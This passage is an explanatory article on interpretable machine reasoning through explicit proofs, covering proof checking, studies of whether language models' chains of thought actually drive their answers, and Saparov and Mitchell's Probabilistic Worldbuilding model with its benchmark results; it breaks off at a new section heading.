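# Interpretable machine reasoning through explicit proofs

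## What does it mean for a machine to reason by proof?

Automated reasoning is the part of computer science that builds programs to draw inferences. Most of these inferences are deductive, as in mathematics. A program takes a question and a set of assumptions, and derives an answer from the assumptions by fixed rules. The derivation is a record that another program, or anyone who knows the rules, can check line by line. A trained neural network leaves no such record. It computes its answer through millions or billions of numerical operations that nobody can read as steps of an argument.

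### Formulas, axioms and rules

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), a formal language is a recursively defined set of strings over a fixed alphabet. A few grammar rules determine which strings count as formulas. The string cat(fae) is a formula that stands for "Fae is a cat". Longer formulas join short ones with symbols such as ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", or begin with ∀x, "for every x". "Every cat is a carnivore" becomes ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)). Each formula has exactly one reading, unlike some English sentences. The encyclopedia's example is "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two possible meanings unless brackets show which parts belong together.

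An axiom is a formula that a system accepts without proof, as a database of pets might accept cat(fae). The set of axioms that a system holds true at a given moment is its theory. For example, cat(fae) and ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)) form a theory of two axioms. Inference rules produce new formulas from existing ones. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) use a form of modus ponens that takes ∀x(f(x) → g(x)) and f(a) and yields g(a). (Textbooks split this into two steps: apply the general formula to the individual a, then draw the consequence.) Applied to the two axioms about cats, the rule yields carnivore(fae). A proof, or derivation, is a list or tree of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule.

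A set of rules is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Modus ponens is sound. Its reverse, which infers f(a) from g(a), is not, since it would conclude from "Cats are carnivores" that any carnivorous dog is a cat. A set of rules is complete if it can derive everything that follows from the axioms, that is, everything true in every situation in which the axioms are true. Modus ponens alone is incomplete. "Cats are mammals" follows from "Cats are carnivores" and "Carnivores are mammals", but as Saparov and He point out, modus ponens cannot derive it, because the rule only produces statements about individuals. First-order logic, the language of individuals, predicates and quantifiers sketched here, has standard rule sets that are both sound and complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) treats soundness as the more important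 property. An incomplete program misses some truths, but an unsound one can derive falsehoods from true information.

### A proof about a cat

Saparov and He generated ProntoQA, a set of small artificial puzzles in which every question has a known proof. One question is whether Fae is herbivorous, and its proof needs one fact and two general rules.

| Line | Formula | In English | Justification |
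|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat(fae) | Fae is a cat | axiom |
| 2 | ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)) | Every cat is a carnivore | axiom |
| 3 | ∀x(carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) | No carnivore is herbivorous | axiom |
| 4 | carnivore(fae) | Fae is a carnivore | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | ¬herbivorous(fae) | Fae is not herbivorous | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |

In the proof tree, line 5 is the root. It branches into lines 3 and 4, and line 4 branches into lines 1 and 2.

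A proof checker, or kernel, can test this without knowing anything about animals. If a line is labeled as an axiom, the checker looks for the formula in the theory. If a line is labeled as modus ponens, the checker compares the shapes of the formulas. Line 2 has the shape ∀x(f(x) → g(x)), with cat for f and carnivore for g, and line 1 has the shape f(a), with fae for a. Line 4 must therefore be carnivore(fae), which it is.

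If line 4 is replaced with mammal(fae), "Fae is a mammal", and nothing else changes, the checker works out the same expected formula as before, finds that line 4 doesn't match it, and rejects the line. Line 5 is also invalid, because line 3 applies only to carnivores and line 4 no longer states that Fae is one, but a checker that works downwards stops at line 4. The final line is unchanged and still correct, so someone who saw only the answer could not tell the intact derivation from the broken one.

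The corrupted line is true of cats, and a longer proof could reach it using the axiom "Carnivores are mammals" from the full puzzle. The checker still rejects it, because the test is whether a line follows from the lines it cites, and neither line 1 nor line 2 is about mammals. No checker of this kind can determine whether the axioms are true of the world.

### Guessing the axioms, and what to do without a proof

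Everything so far has been deduction, which derives what follows from axioms. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing deduction from abduction and induction. Abduction is the search for a fact that would explain an observation. Suppose the theory contains the rule that every cat is a carnivore, and someone observes that Fae is a carnivore, but no axiom gives her species. Adding cat(fae) would explain the observation. Induction is the search for general rules that would cover several cases. Suppose instead that Fae, Sally and Polly are all cats and all turn out to be carnivores. The rule that every cat is a carnivore would cover all three.

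Both are guesses, since Fae could be a dog and the next cat could be an exception. Proof is still involved, because once a system adopts the guess as an axiom, the observation has to follow by ordinary deduction, and a checker can confirm that it does. Several guesses may pass that test. In one of Sun and Saparov's examples, the single rule "All rodents are mammals" explains the same observations as the pair "All rats are mammals" and "All squirrels are mammals". Their scoring favours the single rule because, by Occam's razor, the simpler of two adequate explanations is preferable.

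A system also needs a policy for questions that its theory does not settle. The cat theory proves neither that Fae is striped nor that she is not. The open-world reading treats the claim that she is striped as unknown, while the closed-world reading treats it as false because the system cannot derive it. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) uses puzzles prepared under both readings. One of its theories states that Erin is young and that anyone young and not kind is big. Nothing in the theory shows that Erin is kind, so closed-world reasoning concludes that she is not kind and is therefore big, while open-world reasoning leaves both matters unknown. The theory also states that blue people are kind, so adding the fact that Erin is blue removes the closed-world conclusion that she is big. In ordinary deduction, a new axiom cannot undo an earlier conclusion. The closed-world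 reading suits a railway timetable, where a train that is not listed does not run, but it suits a medical record poorly, because a patient may have an allergy that the record does not mention.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking the cat proof took one comparison per line, but to find it, a program has to choose at each step which rule to apply to which lines. In the full puzzle, carnivores are also mammals, mammals are warm-blooded and are vertebrates, and vertebrates are animals. A program can correctly derive all of this about Fae without getting any closer to what she eats. Saparov and He call such steps misleading, though a checker accepts them. When they tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the language models that OpenAI offered in 2022, most individual steps were valid, but the models went wrong when several valid steps were available and they took one that led away from the goal.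 Those models are long out of date, but any method of proof search has to make the same choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example in which a program proves that something is R from three premises: everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R. The program assumes that nothing is R and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. If it combines lines in every possible way, the record has 21 lines and contains one formula six times. If it always builds on the line it derived last, it needs only eight lines, four of which are assumptions. A checker could easily verify either record. Research problems take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, and for many useful logics no algorithm can always decide whether a conclusion follows.

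Programs of this kind are as old as the field of artificial intelligence. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1965 John Alan Robinson published resolution, the rule behind the example just given: from "p or q" and "not q, or r", infer "p or r". He combined it with unification, a procedure that finds the substitutions that make two expressions identical, so that a program no longer has to try every individual by name. Rule-based expert systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s. They used hand-written if-then rules for tasks such as diagnosing infections, and some could list the rules behind their advice. William McCune's theorem prover EQP settled whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean, a question that Alfred Tarski and many of his students had failed to answer.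 But early symbolic systems were often brittle, according to Saparov and Mitchell's *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (2021). When a new observation contradicted the theory, it was unclear how to repair the theory in a principled way. Researchers working on language turned to networks that learn from examples.

### Answers without proofs

RuleTaker, a neural network from 2020, reads facts, rules and a question in English and outputs "true" or "false". Its answers are accurate, but it gives no derivation to inspect. Its successor, PRover, added a proof to each answer, which made it possible to count how often a right answer comes with a wrong proof. Tafjord and colleagues measured this on 2,003 questions that need five steps of reasoning. PRover answered 99.3% of them correctly but gave a correct proof for only 65.1%, so on at least a third of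 the questions it gave a right answer with a defective proof. Their own system, ProofWriter, matched PRover on answers and got 86.4% of the proofs right. A proof with a single misplaced element scored zero, just as a proof checker would reject it.

Current language models usually write out their reasoning in ordinary prose before they answer. This chain of thought looks more like a proof than a bare "true" does, though no stated rule connects one sentence to the next. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) translated such prose into first-order logic and used a theorem prover to classify each sentence as provable from the premises, refutable from them, or neither. In their opening example, two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, both answer a puzzle correctly. GPT-4o's text contains a valid proof. In GPT-3.5-Turbo's text, two steps introduce information the premises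 do not support, another contradicts the premises, and the remaining steps do not prove the conclusion, so its correct answer may have been luck.

Zheng and colleagues also separate cases that a pass-or-fail verdict would merge. A chain can contain a false step but still include a complete proof that doesn't use it, or it can consist entirely of true statements but lack the decisive step. All of this depends on translating prose into logic accurately, and most of their failures arose in the translation.

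### Readable, checkable, faithful

People who call such a system interpretable may mean that a person can read each formula, that a person or a program can check each step, or that the derivation produced the answer. A derivation that meets the last condition is called faithful. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Proofs from resolution provers can be checked, but they are not easy to read. The provers convert every formula into clauses, which are lists of alternatives without quantifiers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this conversion makes formulas longer and proofs harder for people to follow. By contrast, anyone can read a chain of thought, but there are no rules to check it against.

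Faithfulness is harder to establish because it concerns how the system reached its answer, which a finished proof doesn't necessarily show. PRover's proofs were constructed after the fact, so even a flawless one may have had no bearing on the answer given with it. To avoid this, Tafjord and colleagues built a version of ProofWriter whose network generates a one-step conclusion, adds it to the theory, and repeats until nothing new follows. The system then checks whether the statement in question is among the conclusions, so the answer depends on the derivation by construction. Each step is still the output of a network with 11 billion parameters, however, and the proof doesn't show how the network produced it.

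Chains of thought have no such guarantee, so researchers have to test them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two standards. The weaker one requires the written steps and the answer to match the correct chain, which an after-the-fact explanation can also do. The stronger one requires the answer to follow the written step even when an experimenter has altered that step so that it no longer fits the question. The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) likewise requires both a consistent line of argument and evidence that changing the reasoning changes what comes after it.

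Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran an experiment of this type on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, cut the text off there and made the model continue. Only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer on school arithmetic, compared with 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model rarely corrected the planted error explicitly, so the arithmetic result suggests that its answers there depended little on the written steps. On the hard tasks, the bad step often did determine the answer, unlike a flawless proof that the model doesn't use.

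Editing the text may overstate its influence, because the model can reread the altered transcript and adapt to it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) therefore left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at a written step with activations from a run in which that step had a different value. If the step matters, the answer should switch to one that the experimenters can predict. In Qwen3-4B, the answer switched as predicted for 76.9% of steps, compared with 88.2% when they edited the text. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones.

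That decline conflicts with Jia and Mu's finding that the written text has more influence on harder tasks. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can often redo school arithmetic from the question alone, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used artificial chains of lookups between invented names. Both studies tested only small open models, so their results are weak evidence of how much the largest systems' answers depend on their written reasoning.

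## How can a system work out a theory from the sentences it reads?

The puzzles about Fae came with their axioms already written down, but a program that reads ordinary text has to find its own. Many theories can account for the same few sentences, and the next sentence may contradict the one the program has chosen. Saparov and Mitchell designed the Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model (PWM) to handle both problems by giving every possible theory a probability. The prior is a theory's probability before the program reads anything, and the posterior is its probability given the sentences the program has read. When a sentence contradicts the current theory, the program can switch to another theory that allows for it.

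PWM is a mathematical account of how sentences could arise from a theory. Probabilistic Worldbuilding from Language (PWL) is the program that works in the opposite direction, from sentences to a theory.

### From a theory to a sentence

PWM describes three random steps:

1. Draw a theory T from the prior p(T).
2. For each sentence, draw a proof that uses axioms of T. The conclusion of the proof is a formula, and this formula is the meaning of the sentence.
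3. Draw an English sentence that expresses the formula.

For example, T may contain the axioms that Bob is a cat and that every cat is a mammal. A proof from these axioms can end in mammal(bob), which a grammar can turn into "Bob is a mammal". People don't write this way, but the process assigns a probability to every combination of theory, proofs and sentences. This probability is the product of the probability of the theory, the probability of each proof given the theory, and the probability of each sentence given its formula. PWL receives only the sentences and looks for theories and proofs that make this product large.

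The formulas belong to higher-order logic, which can also describe sets and properties. In size(λx.planet(x)) = 8, λx.planet(x) is the set of planets, so the formula means there are eight planets. Each event gets its own symbol, so "Alex wrote a book" becomes five axioms: c₁ is a book, c₂ is an event of writing, c₃ has the name "Alex", the first participant in c₂ is c₃, and the second participant is c₁. This is clumsier than a single formula write(alex, c₁), but it lets a later sentence add that the writing happened quickly or at night. The parser, the part of PWL that turns sentences into formulas, produces only the claim that something named "Alex" wrote something that is a book. The reasoning part then works out whether the theory already contains this Alex.

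### The prior over theories and proofs

The axioms come from a Dirichlet process, which generates a sequence in which earlier items tend to recur. The i-th draw is a new formula with probability α/(α + i − 1). It repeats a particular earlier formula with probability n/(α + i − 1), where n is the number of times that formula has already been drawn. Saparov and Mitchell set the concentration parameter α to 0.1.

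Suppose the first four draws gave "Every cat is a carnivore" three times and "Fae is a cat" once. The denominator for the fifth draw is 0.1 + 4 = 4.1. The fifth draw gives a new formula with probability 0.1/4.1, or about 2.4%, the rule about cats with probability 3/4.1, or about 73.2%, and the fact about Fae with probability 1/4.1, or about 24.4%.

Each time a proof needs an axiom, it takes the next one in the sequence, so a repeat means that the theory uses the same axiom more than once. The process therefore favours theories that reuse a few axioms many times. At a concentration of 0.1 this preference is very strong, and the expected number of different formulas in 100 draws is only about 1.5. Any real text needs many more axioms. Theories with more axioms can still have a high posterior, because a theory that is too small can't prove the formulas that the sentences express.

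When the process needs a new formula, it builds one from the top down. It first chooses the kind of formula (a negation, a quantified statement, a simple fact such as cat(fae), and so on) and then fills in the parts in the same way. Each choice multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long formulas tend to be less probable than short ones. Together with the preference for reuse, this makes the prior favor simpler theories, in line with Occam's razor. The prior also makes it unlikely that one individual has several names, and it excludes some theories altogether, most importantly those that contradict themselves.

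PWM also has a prior for proofs, which follow natural deduction, a system with rules for introducing and removing each logical symbol. For instance, one may conclude "A and B" from the two premises A and B, and one may conclude A from "A and B". PWM draws the length of a proof from a Poisson distribution with mean 20, chooses a rule for each step, and picks the premises at random from earlier steps. A length of 20 has a probability of 8.9%, and a length of 40 has a probability of about 0.003%. A plain sentence with a subject, a verb and an object takes about 20 steps because the formulas spell out every event and name.

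### Building the first proof

PWL reads one sentence at a time and begins by parsing it. The parser uses the same kind of grammar as *A Probabilistic Generative Grammar for Semantic Parsing* (Saparov and Mitchell, 2016), in which background knowledge makes some meanings more probable than others. In PWL, that knowledge is the current theory. For example, "has" means different things in "a state has a city" and "a state has an area", and what PWL has already read can help the parser choose between them.

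To find the most probable reading, the parser splits all possible readings into groups and computes an upper limit on the probability of any reading in each group. It keeps splitting the group with the highest limit. Once that group contains only one reading, no other reading can be more probable.

PWL now needs some proof of the resulting formula, though not necessarily a good one. A recursive procedure takes the formula apart:

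- To prove "A and B", it proves A and then B.
- To prove "A or B", it tries the two in random order and stops when one succeeds.
- To prove that something with a certain description exists, it tries the individuals in the theory and also a brand-new one.
- To prove a simple fact or a universal rule, it adopts the formula as an axiom.

If a new axiom would break one of the hard constraints, that attempt fails and the procedure tries another option where there is one.

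The order in which the procedure tries candidates matters a great deal for statements of existence. Suppose PWL reads a second sentence about someone named Alex. For each candidate, it counts the parts of the description that already hold (n) and the axioms about the candidate that don't match the description (m). It tries that candidate first with a probability proportional to exp(n − 2m). A candidate with two matches and no mismatches has a weight of about 7.4, one with a match and a mismatch has a weight of about 0.37, and a new individual with neither has a weight of 1. So PWL usually starts with the Alex it has already read about, but it can still infer that there are two.

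### Revising the theory

The first proof often relies on axioms that merely restate the sentence. PWL improves it with Metropolis-Hastings, a method that wanders at random through a space of possibilities and spends more time on the probable ones. At each step it proposes a small change to the proofs, which may also change the theory. It then computes an acceptance ratio, the product of three terms:

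- the prior probability of the new theory divided by that of the old one;
- the probability of the new proofs divided by that of the old ones;
- the probability of proposing the reverse change divided by the probability of proposing this one.

If the product is 1 or more, PWL accepts the change. If the product is 0.2, PWL accepts the change with probability 0.2 and otherwise rejects it.

Only ratios appear here, and this is what makes the computation possible. Because the model excludes invalid theories, the true prior of a valid theory is p(T)/Z, where Z is the sum of p over every valid theory. There are infinitely many of those, so nobody can compute Z. But the ratio for two valid theories is

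(p(T₁)/Z) / (p(T₂)/Z) = p(T₁)/p(T₂),

and Z disappears. The total probability of the observed formulas, which Bayes' theorem places under every posterior, cancels in the same way.

The proofs need a similar correction, because randomly drawn steps may form several separate fragments instead of one proof. Saparov and Mitchell show that the correction is a constant that cancels when two proofs come from the same theory. It may not cancel exactly when a proposal also changes the theory, because a random proof may be more likely to be valid under one theory than under another. It does cancel exactly if the model requires the theory and all its proofs to be valid together, because there is then only one constant.

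One type of proposal replaces a simple fact with an application of a general rule. The published example replaces square(c₁) with an application of the rule that anything that is both a rectangle and a rhombus is a square. PWL picks the rule's conditions at random from the other facts about c₁. Each proposal replaces a single fact, so replacing a group of facts takes several proposals.

Suppose the program has read that Fae, Sally and Polly are cats and that all three are carnivores. Its theory consists of these six facts, each used once. Assume for illustration that a simple fact has a base probability of one in a thousand, and the rule "Every cat is a carnivore" one in a million. The table gives the ratio of the priors for three successive proposals, leaving out the terms for the proofs and the proposals.

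| Proposal | Change in the draws | Ratio of the priors |
|---|---|---|
| Derive "Fae is a carnivore" from the rule | lose one fact, add the rule, use "Fae is a cat" again | about 1/6,100 |
| Derive "Sally is a carnivore" from the rule | lose one fact, use the rule again, use "Sally is a cat" again | about 1,400 |
| Derive "Polly is a carnivore" from the rule | lose one fact, use the rule a third time, use "Polly is a cat" again | about 2,500 |

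In the first proposal, the rule is a thousand times less probable than the fact it replaces. The theory also has seven draws instead of six, which divides the probability by a further 6.1. In the proposal for Sally, the theory already contains the rule, so the change removes a fact with a probability of a thousandth, and only repeated draws lower the prior. Over all three proposals, the prior rises by a factor of about 570.

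So the theory with the rule is much better than the list of facts, but the program has to go through a much worse theory to reach it. In this example, it would accept the first proposal about once in 6,100 attempts. Saparov and Mitchell ran 400 iterations at a time in their experiments. Every hundred iterations, PWL also took 20 exploratory steps in which it accepted every proposal, to help it get unstuck. But those steps only change the sizes of sets and redo earlier choices inside proofs. They don't introduce rules of this kind.

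The other proposals undo such a replacement, change the size the theory gives a set, redo a choice in an existing proof, merge two events, or split merged events. With enough steps, the method visits theories in proportion to their posterior probability, if it can reach all of them. When a new sentence arrives, PWL starts from its current theory and proofs, so it avoids repeating most of the work.

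### Why inventing axioms can be cheaper than proving

Saparov and Mitchell maintain that this kind of abduction is computationally easier than deduction. On the face of it, that contradicts the theoretical literature. *Compilability of Abduction* describes abduction as harder than deduction in general. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports that finding an explanation is NP-hard even when the background knowledge consists only of Horn clauses, which are simple rules with at most one conclusion. (No fast general method is known for any NP-hard problem.)

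The two sides are talking about different problems. In the standard definition, an explanation may use only statements from a list given in advance. It must be consistent with the background knowledge, and together they must entail the observation. A mechanic who wants to know why a car won't start chooses among causes such as a flat battery or an empty tank, and can't give the failure to start as its own explanation. PWL can add any axiom, including the observation itself. If it reads that Fae is striped, it can add striped(fae) as an axiom and prove the sentence in one step. A theorem prover with the same theory would have to derive the claim from the axioms about cats, and might search forever.

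PWL must keep its theory consistent, but no program can decide in general whether a set of first-order formulas is consistent. PWL therefore keeps track of the sets that a theory mentions, and rejects the theory if a set has more provable members than its stated size, or if something provably both belongs to a set and doesn't. PWL must also find a good explanation, but its search may get stuck before it does, as the example of the three cats suggests.

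Tafjord and colleagues tested a more restricted form of abduction with a trained network. Given a theory and a claim that it can't prove, the network had to list every fact that would by itself make the claim provable if added to the theory, excluding the claim itself, which would be a trivial answer. In one example, "Dave is rough" becomes provable if Dave is young or if Dave is smart. The network gave exactly the right list for 93.5% of artificial questions with theories from the deepest dataset, and for 83.5% of questions on small hand-written theories. It missed more facts when the resulting proof was longer, finding 98.7% of those that completed a one-step proof and 78.1% of those that completed a five-step proof.

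### How PWL answers a question

To decide whether a statement is true, PWL adds it to the text as one more observation and estimates the probability of the whole. It then does the same with the statement's negation. If the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by less than 2,000, PWL answers "unknown". Otherwise it answers "true" if the probability with the statement is larger, and "false" if the probability with the negation is larger.

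A difference of 2,000 in log probability corresponds to a ratio with more than 860 digits. This is far larger than an ordinary standard of evidence because of the way PWL treats names. If the theory proves that Bill is a bird, the program can still accommodate "Bill is not a bird" by assuming a second Bill. To discourage this, Saparov and Mitchell set the prior so that giving two individuals the same name lowers the log probability by 2,000. If the text determines whether Bill is a bird, one of the two statements requires a second Bill, which produces the large difference. If it doesn't, PWL can accommodate either statement by adding an ordinary axiom, and the difference stays small.

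The threshold therefore tests whether a statement follows from the text, even though the calculation uses probabilities. It doesn't measure a degree of confidence, such as 80% for a claim that is likely but unproved. Saparov and Mitchell also haven't shown that the posterior probabilities are well calibrated, since their tests score only the final answers.

PWL uses its proofs to produce its answers, unlike PRover, whose proofs come after the fact. PWL computes its estimates by summing over the theories and proofs it has visited. Saparov published the code as *Probabilistic Worldbuilding from Language*, and it has a console where a user can type in sentences and inspect the resulting theory and proofs. These may include axioms that PWL invented, which remain guesses even when the proofs are valid. No single proof explains an answer of "unknown", because that answer depends on comparing two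 sums.

### The ProofWriter test

The ProofWriter dataset contains five main collections of about 100,000 questions each. A program generated the theories in a formal language and translated them into simple English with templates. The collections differ in how many reasoning steps their questions can require, up to five. Each theory comes with all possible proofs of everything that follows from it, and some questions have more than 3,000 proofs. For a further collection, crowdworkers paraphrased the English, turning "Bob is cold" into sentences such as "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold".

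Saparov and Mitchell used the open-world version of a separate part called Birds-Electricity, with 5,270 questions about 140 small theories. People wrote its rules by hand. The bird questions all concern one theory about which birds can fly, given in two wordings. The circuit questions combine fixed sets of five to twelve rules with two to five facts about a particular circuit. None of the systems had seen examples from this part.

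The two baselines were networks that Tafjord and colleagues had trained on other parts of the dataset. One writes the answer and the whole proof at once, and the other derives one conclusion at a time. The difference matters when proofs are longer than those in the training data. After training on proofs of up to three steps, the all-at-once network got 35.1% of five-step open-world proofs right, and the iterative one got 86.4%. Saparov and Mitchell ran PWL with two different logics.

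| Section | Questions | All-at-once network | Iterative network | PWL, classical | PWL, intuitionistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity 1 | 162 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Electricity 2 | 180 | 91.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Electricity 3 | 624 | 92.0% | 94.6% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Electricity 4 | 4,224 | 91.6% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Birds 1 | 40 | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Birds 2 | 40 | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
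| All | 5,270 | 92.0% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 100% |

Classical logic accepts the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false, even if nobody can tell which. In intuitionistic logic, which does not assume this law, proving "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B.

One of the circuit questions shows why the choice matters. The text states that the switch is on. It also gives two rules: the circuit is complete if it has the switch and the switch is on, and the circuit is complete if it does not have the switch. The text does not state or imply whether the circuit has the switch. Is the circuit complete?

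A classical reasoner assumes that the circuit either has the switch or doesn't, and concludes that it is complete in both cases. If it has the switch, one rule implies that it is complete, because the switch is on. If it doesn't, the other rule implies the same. An intuitionistic reasoner can't make this argument, because there is no proof that the circuit has the switch or that it lacks it. The dataset's labels follow intuitionistic reasoning, so its answer is "unknown".

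With classical logic, PWL disagreed with the labels on 346 questions, all about circuits. On questions like this one, "true" is wrong only by the dataset's convention. Some of the 346 may be different, because the choice of logic also changes how PWL builds its first proofs. Saparov and Mitchell think classical logic is the better default for most real reasoning, so the 100% comes from the setting that suits the test, not the one they would generally recommend.

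They also warn that the systems are not perfectly comparable. Tafjord and colleagues wanted to show that a network can learn to reason from examples. PWL has the rules of logic built in, and the test measures whether it can read sentences from a new domain and reason about them correctly. Four in five questions come from Electricity 4, so the overall averages mostly reflect one set of twelve rules. The texts also state the general rules outright, so a perfect score doesn't show that PWL can discover rules itself, which is the harder part of working out a theory.

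### Questions about imaginary geography

For a test with richer language, Saparov and Mitchell created FictionalGeoQA, a set of 600 questions about invented places. They started from an older collection of geography questions and, for each question, wrote a passage that contains the information needed to answer it and some irrelevant sentences. About two-thirds of the sentences come from Simple English Wikipedia. They changed all the place names so that a language model couldn't rely on facts from its training data.

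One passage gives the lengths of three rivers in Wulstershire: the Giffeleney at 413 kilometres, the Wulstershire at 830 and the Elsuir at 207. It also states that rivers shorter than 400 kilometres are not major. The question is which rivers in Wulstershire are not major. To reach the answer, the Elsuir, the reader has to apply a definition that holds only in this passage.

The evaluation compared PWL, here using classical logic, with UnifiedQA, a 2020 question-answering system based on a large language model. Other systems in the comparison joined a parser to a conventional theorem prover. The parsers included Boxer, which covers a wide range of English, and the provers included Vampire, which works in first-order logic.

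| Questions | Number | UnifiedQA | Boxer + Vampire | PWL's parser + Vampire | PWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 33.8% | 9.7% | 9.0% | 43.1% |
| Superlatives ("longest river") | 210 | 29.5% | 0% | 0% | 40.5% |
| Definitions such as "major" | 150 | 7.3% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Negation | 102 | 14.7% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| Passages of 100 sentences or more | 100 | 43.0% | 14.0% | 4.0% | 45.0% |
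| Arithmetic | 20 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Counting | 30 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With another prover, E, in place of Vampire, Boxer again scored 9.7% and PWL's parser scored 5.0%. The most informative comparison is between PWL and its own parser joined to Vampire, because both start from the same readings of the sentences. Replacing the abductive part with a theorem prover lowered the score from 43.1% to 9.0%. The formulas rely heavily on sets, so the provers needed extra axioms about sets, and the number of possible derivations then exploded for almost all questions. PWL could adopt an axiom and continue. This supports the claim that abduction can take less computation than deduction, at least for this way of representing meaning. The provers might have done better with a representation designed for them.

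PWL's largest advantage over UnifiedQA was on questions with definitions like that of a major river, which it got right more than four times as often. The two tied at 33.5% on questions whose definitions only give a word's ordinary meaning, such as "population" meaning the number of people living in a place. PWL got none of the counting questions right, even though its formal language can express the size of a set. It also got all 30 questions that combined four of the dataset's difficulties wrong, while UnifiedQA got 23.3% of them right. These groups of questions are small, and UnifiedQA is too old to show how current language models would do.

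### What stands in the way of larger theories

PWL produced readings for 79.8% of the material in FictionalGeoQA. Boxer produced readings for all of it, but they were often wrong. Saparov and Mitchell wrote PWL's grammar rules by hand and trained the rest of the parser on only 55 labelled sentences, mostly about astronomy, and a list of 122 nouns, adjectives and verbs. This is far less data than a language model is trained on, but every construction missing from the grammar requires more manual work. For example, the grammar has no rules for questions inside other sentences, and it can't handle spelling mistakes. The parser also can't handle most ordinary paragraphs, because it treats each sentence in isolation and so can't determine what "it" refers to when the answer is in the previous sentence.

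Saparov and Mitchell also set the priors by hand, choosing values that seemed reasonable and adjusting them while running the program on toy examples. They expect many other distributions to work just as well, which may be true for questions whose answers follow from the text, where a penalty of 2,000 outweighs everything else. The choice of prior matters more when several theories fit the observations and only the prior separates them. Neither of their tests measured how the program's conclusions would change under a different prior.

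PWL handled passages of more than 100 sentences, but two things make much longer passages difficult. When it adds an axiom, it checks consistency against the whole theory, although most of the theory may be unrelated to the new axiom. It also chooses which proofs to revise without regard to the question, so if the question is about rivers, it may spend its time on proofs about something else. Saparov and Mitchell suggest checking only the relevant part of the theory and choosing revisions based on the question.

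The search sometimes gets stuck on a theory that no single small change can improve. It can create only rules built from simple facts, such as "anything that is a rectangle and a rhombus is a square". It cannot create a rule whose condition contains its own quantifier, such as "a state that borders every other state is central", though PWL can read such a rule in a text if its grammar covers the sentence. Further kinds of revision have been proposed, including one that splits an individual in two when the theory describes it as both a cat and a dog.

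### After the Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model

As of October 2026, no successor seems to have extended PWM to larger texts. Saparov's research page, *Reasoning Capabilities and Limitations of Large-scale Natural Language Understanding Models*, describes work on what language models can and can't do. Other researchers have used parts of the idea, usually replacing the hand-written components with a language model.

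In *Language and Experience* (2025), a theory is a short program that states the rules of a video game. The system updates the probability of each theory using its own play and advice in English. To measure how well a theory fits the advice, a language model estimates how likely a speaker who believed the theory would be to give that advice. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) pairs each hypothesis, written in English, with a Python program. Shorter descriptions have a higher prior, and the system runs the program to check whether the hypothesis fits the evidence. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) also keeps a posterior over hypotheses written in ordinary language, and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo.

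These systems avoid the hand-written grammar, but they don't derive each observation from axioms by rules of logic. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) uses a method closer to proof. It samples sets of commonsense premises that a text leaves unstated, then adds up the probabilities of the sets that, combined with the text, entail a claim.

Sun and Saparov tested how well language models propose hypotheses, using puzzles about invented categories such as "dalpist" and "wumpus". Each puzzle gives part of a theory and some observations, and the model has to supply the missing axioms. A set of hypotheses scores higher if the proofs use each hypothesis more often on average. In one example, the best answer has three hypotheses that the proofs use nine times in all, an average of three. A valid but wasteful answer has five hypotheses used ten times in all, an average of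 two, so its score is two-thirds, which is its average divided by the best answer's. Sun and Saparov justify this measure with a prior over theories and proofs much like PWM's, in which a theory with fewer axioms is more probable.

When a single axiom was missing from a simple hierarchy of categories, all the models tested were right more than 80% of the time. With several axioms missing and one more level in the hierarchy, accuracy fell below 50% for most of them. GPT-5.4 and o3, reasoning models from OpenAI, did better than the older Llama 3 70B, but they too found a valid explanation more often than they found the simplest one. Common faults included rules in the wrong direction, such as "All mammals are cats", and hypotheses that just repeated an observation. A prior like PWM's would give these repetitions a low score, but it can't rank a better hypothesis that the language model never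 proposes.

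## What other ways are there to assign probabilities to theories?

PWM assigns probabilities to whole theories and their proofs, using a Dirichlet process that favours axioms it has already drawn. Some other systems generate general laws from a grammar, so a law's probability depends on the grammar choices needed to write it. Others treat the laws as certain and assign probabilities only to individual facts. A third line of work deals with uncertainty about what known axioms imply, such as whether a conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

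### Laws from a grammar

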